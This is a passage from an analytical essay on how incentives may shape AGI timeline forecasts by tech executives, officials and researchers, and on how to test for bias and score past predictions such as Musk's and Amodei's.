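The scientists showed that the claim had a poor source, but they didn't show that it was false. They also complained that it lacked "formal proof", but nobody can prove a forecast, whether its date is early or late. AI has since improved enough that "approaching human reasoning" is a defensible description of AI in 2026, though the phrase is too vague to score as right or wrong.

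The Commission's later conduct is a better reason to doubt that the date mattered much to it. Nine days after the letter appeared, the Commission proposed delaying many of the EU's rules on high-risk AI by up to 16 months because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. But officials who expected human-like reasoning within months would surely have hurried the standards along.

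### David Sacks and the 2026 accord

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception, the White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post. He said doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar test scores, kept overtaking one another and were becoming more specialised. But he added that "this could change", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) noted.

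His evidence concerned whether one company would pull ahead, which doesn't settle when AGI will arrive, since five companies could all reach it in the same year. It also came too soon to refute *AI 2027*, whose predicted take-off was still more than a year away.

The post suited an administration that opposed strict regulation. In January 2026, Sacks warned that pessimism could cost America the AI race, Fortune (2026) reported. In May, Trump called off the signing of an order on advanced AI a few hours before it was due to take place. He reportedly did so after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. Officials who fear a rival can thus argue for building AI faster without predicting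 an early date, or any date.

In September, the heads of the major AI companies called for a slowdown. Sacks responded that "this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Trump wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws, and Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was "a start", and Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

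The accord was a response to what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. The policy Sacks favoured had hardly changed since 2025, even if the accord may look like a retreat from his confidence that year. His reason for light regulation in 2025 was that the take-off story had failed, and in 2026 it was that the companies had promised to police themselves. When a speaker's reasons change but the preferred policy does not, the speaker may be choosing reasons to fit the policy. Sacks could still sincerely believe that heavy regulation would do more harm than good.

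Part of his 2025 argument has also held up, because several American companies still compete at the frontier. His dismissal of self-improvement looks weaker now that Anthropic reports handing much of its research to AI.

The accord is poor evidence of when officials expect AGI. Outside audits make sense for models already on sale, and a government that expected superintelligence next year might want strict laws, or none for fear of losing to China.

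### When all AI is "Super Intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's explanation that today's systems represent "a new era". But the order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that pursue goals set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That would include a program that recommends films. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), confirms that the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

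Before the order, an official's choice to write "superintelligence" suggested that the official took AI beyond human ability seriously. Agencies are now under orders to use the phrase whether they expect such AI in 2028 or never. According to Giella, the State Department describes a project on AI supply chains as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence". The Energy Department announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", although half the listed projects from its Office of Science still had "AI" in their names.

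A researcher who counted the phrase "Super Intelligence" in federal documents would find a jump after September 2026 unrelated to anyone's forecast. Likewise, an official who promises "Super Intelligence in every hospital by 2028" may mean only that hospitals will buy more software.

Politico described Trump's order renaming AI as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", according to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Trump says the new term is more accurate. Whatever the motive, the change makes it harder to discuss proposals such as Senator Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, which uses the word in its older sense.

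Politicians outside the executive branch can still choose their words. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a model that had reached superintelligence or come close. If Lieu used the term that way, listeners could infer something about his beliefs.

The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). If Congress passed a definition requiring abilities beyond those of humans, official uses of "Super Intelligence" could become informative again. For now, readers can replace the term with "AI" wherever a federal agency uses it and check whether the statement still contains a forecast.

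### When officials know more than the public

Officials sometimes have evidence of their own. In June 2026 Trump signed a reduced version of the order he had rejected in May. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists "classified benchmarking" (testing models and keeping the results secret) among the order's measures. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in the autumn Trump also put Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

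Early access gives officials a narrow advantage in forecasting. Testing a model a month before its release helps someone forecast next spring, but hardly helps them forecast 2032. The company's own staff will have known the model for longer. The June order is mainly about cybersecurity, so testers will learn more about how well AI can hack than about how well it can do science or run a business. Intelligence agencies may have a larger advantage in judging foreign laboratories, whose progress American companies can't easily observe.

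Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes some of its findings. In December 2025 it reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. This kind of official statement is useful because the institute took the measurements itself and later tests could show the finding to be wrong.

Secret evidence is harder to weigh than public evidence. In the late 1950s American intelligence officers tried to predict how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave lower ones. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The three services had seen much the same classified reports, so access to them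 did not stop the services' interests from influencing their forecasts.

An official who relies on tests can usually name the agency that ran them and the ability they measured, even if the scores are secret. When the scientists asked the Commission for its evidence, however, it cited three chief executives.

### Expert reports that give a range

The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after hosting an AI summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate members of a panel that comments on drafts. The writers have the final say, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. Even so, writers who must answer comments from so many reviewers are unlikely to settle on a single year.

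According to the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, progress up to 2030 could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research. Almost no outcome could prove that wrong. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, was more specific when he forecast major risks within 5 to 10 years. The report is much vaguer because it has to represent experts who disagree with him.

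The extremes of the range are still informative. Cautious reviewers tend to remove claims that sound absurd, but this panel kept the possibility of dramatic acceleration before 2030. A minister therefore contradicts the report by dismissing that possibility as science fiction or by citing the report as a forecast of AGI by 2030.

The RAND review, though not an official document, offers governments a way to plan without choosing a date. Sarma and colleagues say governments should plan for early AGI even if they think it unlikely, as they should for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. They suggest agreeing in advance on events that would force a change of plan. Officials would have to revise any plans that assumed a late date if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research.

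Officials would need the companies' help to know when research had passed the halfway mark. According to Hashim and colleagues, Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. That is the company's own figure, and "leads" may not mean the same as "substantially automates". Unless governments can inspect the underlying records, they may just repeat a company's claim, as von der Leyen did.

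## Checking whether a speaker's incentive changed what was said

An executive who would profit from AGI in 2028 might predict that date because of the profit or because of the evidence. The executive might also have taken the job because they already expected AGI by then. Five tests can help separate these explanations, but each needs a different kind of record, and few speakers have left all five.

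### Did the date move when the job changed?

If a new job or a block of shares has changed someone's forecast, the date should move soon afterwards, in the direction that suits the company. Checking this requires a forecast the speaker made before they had anything to gain from the date.

Shane Legg has one of the longest records of this kind. In December 2009 he wrote on his blog that he had been predicting for ten years that AI of roughly human level would arrive by about 2025. His new, more careful estimate gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In October 2023, still at Google, Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he repeated that figure in late 2025. His estimate had hardly changed since 2009, even though his financial interest in AGI had grown enormously.

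DeepMind and Google therefore can't be the source of Legg's date. But he may have started an AGI company because he expected AGI fairly soon, which is a selection effect. Someone known for one date for 15 years may also be reluctant to change it. And the date can stay the same while the definition of AGI changes. By 2025 Legg was forecasting "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which may be easier to reach than what he had in mind in 2009.

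Daniel Kokotajlo's record is harder to interpret. His median fell from 2030 to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI in 2022, which is consistent with the job having influenced him. But *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that he also moved his median more than two years later, and then at least a year and a half earlier, while he was running the AI Futures Project. The three-year change around the time he joined OpenAI was not much larger than these.

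A survey's average can change simply because different people answer. Following individuals avoids this problem, but their dates still need to be compared with those of similar people whose jobs didn't change. Suppose a researcher joins an AI company and moves their median from 2040 to 2032. If similar researchers who stayed at universities moved from 2045 to 2038 over the same period, new evidence probably accounts for about seven of the eight years, and the new job could account for the other one. Geoffrey Hinton's case is simpler, since he changed his date before he left Google.

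What people say in the week they change jobs is often the least useful evidence, because both employers are paying attention. When Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, he explained his reasons at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself but had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. Many others presumably do the same, but few disclose it. A better check is to compare what someone said a year before the move with what they say a year after it.

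### Did the speaker say the same thing in private?

A company that privately expected AGI in 2040 while telling the public 2028 would be misstating its timeline. Outsiders rarely see private forecasts, but Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of its founders' early emails public.

Ilya Sutskever's July 2017 email estimating the cost of AGI also gave a rough date. He told Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use so much computing that, with the right algorithm, they had a real chance of "waking up to AGI". He thought finding the algorithm would take two to four more years. Together, these estimates imply AGI between 2023 and 2025 at the earliest.

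In public OpenAI was much vaguer. In its December 2015 launch announcement, it said it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, and in April 2018 it called the timeline to AGI uncertain when it introduced its charter. That November Sutskever told a conference that people should take the possibility of near-term AGI seriously. If anything, the founders gave an earlier date in private, so they were not hyping a date in public that they privately doubted.

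But a private email can be a sales pitch too. Musk was OpenAI's most important backer, and the same email asked for more chips and staff. An early date and a low price were the two things most likely to persuade him. Sutskever also wrote "in as little as", so he gave Musk only the early end of a range. The best private evidence would be a forecast that someone wrote for their own use, or for colleagues with no money to give.

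The released emails also contain little about dates. Musk and OpenAI were fighting over control, money and whether the company had abandoned its charitable purpose, so neither side had much reason to publish the founders' forecasts. Each side chose documents that helped its case. Emails from 2017 also can't show whether Sam Altman believed what he said about AGI in 2025.

A more recent comparison concerns slowing down. In September 2026, Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering holding back its most advanced AI. That Friday, he told Fortune that the company had discussed pauses. Ma (2026) reports both statements in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. They agree, but an OpenAI staff meeting is barely private. Bloomberg had reported his remarks within days, and he must have known that someone would.

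### Do people with different interests answer differently?

Most speakers leave no private record, but researchers can survey people with different stakes using the same question. If company staff lean toward early dates because of their shares, they should give earlier dates than academics and officials who follow the subject as closely.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists. When the institute introduced the panel in 2025, it reported no systematic differences between these groups' forecasts, which is evidence against a large bias from working in the industry. The experts put real effort into their answers, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

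But the groups were too small to rule out a modest slant. The industry members also volunteered to answer long surveys about probabilities, so they may be more careful than the executives whose dates reach the news. The result is therefore better evidence about AI company employees in general than about their bosses.

The panel's June 2026 results add a comparison with superforecasters, few of whom have careers in AI. Both groups forecast when a commercially available AI system would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, while costing no more than five times as much as a person. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Half the probability in the median expert forecast fell between 2039 and 2065, so the three-year difference is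 trivial.

Leaving out the assumption that the milestone arrives this century makes these dates look earlier than they are. The median expert gave that only an 80% chance, so a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 under the assumption is about a 40% chance overall. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. The question also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so a member who expects colleagues to be slow to agree should give a later date than the one when they expect AGI to exist.

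Comparing how groups with different incentives revise their forecasts can also help. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. Among those who answered both times, experts raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters have less to gain from impressive AI, yet their average rose about twice as much, which suggests that both groups were responding to evidence.

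A survey question that leaves out some views can make a group of sceptics and a group of enthusiasts look more alike than they are. The online critique *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey* objects that one question offered only slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no "none of these" option. Someone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario had to pick "slow", the same answer as people who believed in that scenario.

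Anthropic's own poll, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found a much wider gap. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its staff mostly the same questions, according to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
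| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |

Selection alone could produce the gap in the first row. About 64 American adults expect such a discovery for every 100 who don't, compared with about 1,010 for every 100 among the staff who replied. If believers were 16 times as likely as doubters to end up at Anthropic, the whole gap would appear without anyone changing their mind or misreporting their view.

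A factor of 16 sounds implausible, but the factor could be much smaller because Anthropic doesn't hire from the general public. If 70% of the engineers and researchers it might hire already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, believers would need to be only about four times as likely as doubters to join. People who think AI is about to transform science have an obvious reason to want to work there.

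Money is another possible explanation, since staff who hope to be rich may find it easy to believe that their product will soon win Nobel prizes. When Anthropic's staff answered the poll in August, they already knew that the company had filed to sell shares. *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (Mills, 2026) reported that month that Dario Amodei was worried about people joining for the wrong reasons. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company's listing in November made hundreds of its people millionaires.

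Staff may also know more. Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to different experiences of AI, since both groups similarly linked AI doing more of their own work to higher unemployment. The groups also largely agreed about what AI could already do. If Anthropic's staff were exaggerating to promote their product, we might expect them to exaggerate its present abilities as well.

A single poll can't separate these explanations. Anthropic could ask new employees for their timelines in their first week and again two years later. They would arrive with early dates if selection were the cause, but their dates would move earlier after they joined if it were the job or the shares. Comparing them with people who turned down Anthropic's offers would also help.

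### Does the statement hurt the speaker?

People have little reason to invent claims that harm them, so courts sometimes accept such claims as evidence when they would reject other hearsay. Yann LeCun made such a claim when he insisted that language models would not lead to human-level AI while his employer, Meta, was betting on them. Sam Altman seems to have made another when he admitted that AI had changed the economy more slowly than he expected.

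Altman recalled on David Senra's podcast in August 2026 that he had thought in 2023 that GPT-4 would quickly open the software business to newcomers. He said "I was wrong about a few things", including the speed, because "the economy just has so much inertia", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. People kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. According to Huxiu's *奥特曼：AI仍未到“iPhone时刻”，经济惯性让技术适应慢于预期* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, he was disagreeing with Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, who expected 2026 to be the year that reshuffled every business.

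OpenAI needs businesses to change their habits, and investors pay more for revenue that arrives sooner. On that view, the admission hurt him, so it deserves more weight than another promise of rapid change would.

But Altman had other audiences. In the same interview he complained that people in the industry had made AI seem scary by talking about catastrophe and vanishing jobs. Slow change is reassuring, and he said it would make the transition smoother. Blaming the economy's inertia also suggests that OpenAI's products work and that customers are just slow to adopt them.

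Altman had been softening his views on jobs for months. In May he said AI would not cause a global "jobs apocalypse", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). In June, Schwartz's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'* (2026) described him as pleased that one of his biggest fears had not come true. Amodei had also changed his emphasis, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026). In 2025 he had warned that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years, but by May 2026 he was stressing how much more productive people could become. Wallstreetcn attributed the change partly to the approaching share sales and to public hostility toward AI.

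It also cited evidence that could have changed an honest person's mind. In data on almost 22,000 American companies, those spending the most on AI had increased their staff by 10.2%. The evidence and the incentives moved in the same direction at about the same time, so we can't tell from the change of tone which one mattered. Altman's admission is still decent evidence that businesses adopted AI more slowly than he expected, but it barely supports a later AGI date, because he was talking about customers' habits and said the necessary technology already existed.

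Evan Hubinger's reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a stronger statement against interest. Hubinger still worked there, and the company was weeks away from publishing its prospectus. He agreed with Coxon and said that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. This seems unlikely to have helped his employer sell shares, but he may have gained standing among other safety researchers by being candid.

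### Has the speaker given anything up?

A sacrifice can be better evidence of a belief than a statement, if it wouldn't have been worth making without that belief. To be evidence about timelines, the belief also has to be about the date. Many sacrifices by people in AI show that they think it is dangerous, but they could think that and still expect AGI in 2045.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned. He said his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares. Kokotajlo therefore lost nothing, but he could not have known that when he refused.

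His refusal is strong evidence that he sincerely wanted to warn people, which makes it less likely that he deliberately misstated his dates. It is weaker evidence for his median of 2027, because he had said he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and someone with a median of 2035 could have refused for the same reason. An early date does make the sacrifice easier to understand, since money matters less to someone who expects the world to change completely before they can spend it.

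Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning before any had vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left after four months and that employees had to stay six months before any shares became theirs. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described him in its headline as having worked at the lab for three years, in which case he would have given up much less by resigning. His time at OpenAI may explain the difference.

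Coxon could have waited two more months, received the shares and posted the same message. Leaving when he did suggests that he thought the matter urgent or could not bear to stay. Mills notes that researchers at other companies had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares in hand. But Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, and his resignation post had more than 115 million views within a day or so, an audience most researchers never get. He could not have counted on that, but someone who plans to write or campaign might gladly give up some shares for it.

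He also wrote that the industry's staff "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. His resignation makes it more credible that he had heard colleagues say this, but it doesn't make "could" more precise or show whether they are right. There is also a selection effect, because researchers who stay in their jobs don't make the news.

Bets are easier to interpret, because the odds imply a minimum level of confidence. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet Gary Marcus that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do at least eight of ten hard tasks, such as writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The loser would give money to charity, $20,000 if it was Brundage and $2,000 if it was Marcus. If Brundage cared only about the money, he would accept those odds only if he thought his chance of winning was at least 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or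 about 91%. But the money goes to charity and the bet brought both men publicity, so either might have accepted somewhat worse odds than his beliefs justified.

A bet on the end of the world needs a different design, because someone who correctly predicted it could never collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 up front. If humanity survives until 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation. For someone who expects to survive, this is a 13-year loan at an interest rate of about 5.5% above inflation. Anyone willing to borrow at that rate could take Yudkowsky's side without believing that AI will kill anyone. The amount is also too small to be much evidence of what either man believes.

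OpenAI's decision to postpone its own listing is the hardest of these cases to judge. On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon's resignation, Altman said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, also quote him as happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company". A listing could have valued OpenAI at $1 trillion, so giving one up for safety would seem an enormous sacrifice.

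But OpenAI was already leaning toward a delay in June, according to a *New York Times* report that Ma cites. A major consideration then was the listing of Musk's company SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly fallen. War with Iran was also unsettling the markets. OpenAI was considering the delay before the summer's worst incidents, so safety can't have been the whole reason for it, though those incidents may have led to the final decision.

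The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Flat revenue would make any company reluctant to disclose its finances, but most of the flat period came after Altman's interview, so it could have influenced him only if he expected it. The poor market for new shares is the better rival explanation.

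OpenAI also gives up much less by postponing its listing than by cancelling it. It can list in 2027, perhaps at a higher price, and can raise money privately until then. Berkowitz and Phifer point out that the announcement put pressure on Amodei, who was calling for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares. A company with no worries about safety could therefore have made the same decision and given the same explanation. Altman may well have meant what he said, but the delay is weak evidence that he did, and even weaker evidence of when he expects AGI. OpenAI would have been more convincing if it had held back a finished model that customers wanted while its rivals kept selling theirs.

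## Whose past predictions came true

If incentives distort forecasts, people who profit from early dates should usually predict dates that turn out too early, and people who profit from late dates should usually predict dates that turn out too late. Nobody can check this for AGI yet, but the dates given in many smaller predictions about AI have now passed.

### Twenty years away since 1950

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a collection of 257 predictions made from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when a speaker gave a range and the median answer when the prediction came from a poll of experts.

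Dates 16 to 25 years ahead were especially common, making up 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". A date twenty years away is convenient for researchers because it is close enough to make their work seem important but far enough away that they may have retired before anyone can check. The data gave little support to another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

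Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had put human-level AI about as many years ahead as newer predictions did. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that the newer predictions shared the old ones' faults. But until human-level AI exists, a predicted date can fail only by being too early. A 1990 prediction that AI was 200 years away may have been much less accurate than the fifteen, but it would not appear among the failures.

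Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that they had apparently mistaken a column showing how each person reached a date for one showing who was an expert. They therefore counted five people, including Ray Kurzweil, in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

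Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by occupation. Among AGI researchers, 54% of dates were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. We would expect this if people building AGI preferred a convenient date, but Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Selection could also explain the difference. AI Impacts knew of little evidence that bias had caused the clustering (*Accuracy of AI Predictions*, 2015).

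Judging the whole field by Simon's and Minsky's famous predictions would also make it look more reckless than it was. In 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, the British researcher Donald Michie asked 63 people working in or near AI when machines would reach adult human level. Only 17 chose 20 years or less, while nearly three-quarters chose 50 years (20 people) or longer (26 people), according to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Sotala's behalf.

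### How to keep a fair score

The scorer should write out each forecast as an event, a probability, a date and a condition before looking up what happened. Otherwise the scorer may be tempted to read a friend's forecast generously and an opponent's strictly. Armstrong and Sotala suggest judging non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them, which would also help when scoring chief executives' predictions.

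The scorer should also choose which forecasts to grade before knowing how they turned out, for instance by grading every forecast in a set of interviews or every question in a survey. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved unambiguously (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Some of the others were not yet due. The scorer should include any forecasts that nobody can settle in the speaker's record, because otherwise a speaker who is usually vague would have a short, clean one.

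A forecaster's record needs to show whether each wrong prediction was too early or too late, as well as by how much. Someone who is three years too early on one milestone and three years too late on another is inaccurate but shows no slant toward early or late dates.

If the speaker gave a probability, the scorer can square the difference between it and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave a 2% chance to something that then happened gets a penalty of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50%. One large penalty is weak evidence of a bad forecaster, since events with a true probability of 2% happen one time in fifty. Over many questions, the scorer can compare the forecaster's average penalty with that of a simple rule, such as assuming the current trend will continue.

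### Dates that came too soon

Elon Musk made some of the clearest predictions that turned out to be too early. In July 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In 2024 he wrote that it would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and as of November even Lifland and colleagues thought AI had yet to become better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

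Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, so he can't have chosen his 2020 date to raise money for it. He may just be optimistic about technology in general. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure", but Tesla didn't begin even a small service until 2025.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor, who wrote "The AI Timelines Scam", grades 12 predictions about 2025, including both of Musk's later AI forecasts. Nine were too early, one was too late, one was right and one was partly right. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of the year. Taylor's own prediction was the one that was too late, because she had expected AI still to fail at easy word puzzles.

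The nine misses out of 12 are weaker evidence of hype than they seem, because there is a selection effect, which Taylor acknowledges, and most of the 12 predictions did not come from company leaders.

Some of the predictions she lists for later years look much better. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. In November 2026 AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so Schmidt was off by months at most. A reader who ignored him because he invests in AI would have missed a good forecast.

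Groups without a product to sell have also predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI had progressed in 2025 at roughly 65% of the pace in its scenario.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. That week, in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, Fore (2025) took him to mean 90% of all code produced, and a photo caption changed his "may" to "will".

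Six months later the forecast was plainly false for the software industry as a whole, as ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F.

Amodei disagreed. In an interview that autumn, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written just over seven months after the forecast, estimates that AI wrote about 50% of the code that staff across the company had added to shared codebases. The share was probably closer to 90% counting all useful code, including scripts that someone ran once and threw away.

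Claude's share of Anthropic's code then kept rising, to more than 80% in May 2026. In September, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October. Ducellier (2026) put the figure in the headline of *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*.

| Whose code | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's most automated teams | About 90%, so the forecast was right | Right |
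| All code added to Anthropic's shared codebases | About 50%, so it was wrong | Over 90%, so it was right but up to a year late |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Perhaps near 90% | No separate figure |
| All professional software | Wrong | No reliable count |

The last row may eventually count in Amodei's favour too. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast in March 2026. The blogger had expected to find it laughable but came away with the impression, not based on any measurement, that AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code.

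The second row is probably the fairest reading, since Amodei introduced the forecast with "what we are finding". On that reading he was too early, as one would expect from his incentives, but right about something many people had found absurd. Redwood Research interprets his words as roughly a 65% chance that it would happen within six months. The squared penalty for that forecast is 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a coin flip.

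His later claim that the forecast had come true is more worrying than the miss. Redwood Research notes that he had an incentive to imply that he had been right and that AI was progressing fast. It advises putting little trust in his offhand remarks unless a more official source supports them. The prospectus is such a source, because investors can sue over a false figure.

Even a correct forecast about code would be weak evidence about jobs. Fore reported that Amodei's prediction "could kill thousands of jobs", but Amodei had said in the same talk that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

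Narrower wording would have avoided much of this argument. In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg predicted that AI might do half the development on one Meta project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). He was clearly talking about Meta's code, but outsiders would need the company's records to check whether he was right.

### Milestones that came sooner than expected

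In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI. Its report on the first results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. One was whether, by 2025, AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

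Both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, experts had given the actual outcome an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Four questions are a small sample, especially since the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, affected all of them.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So the superforecasters were not sceptical of all new technology. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

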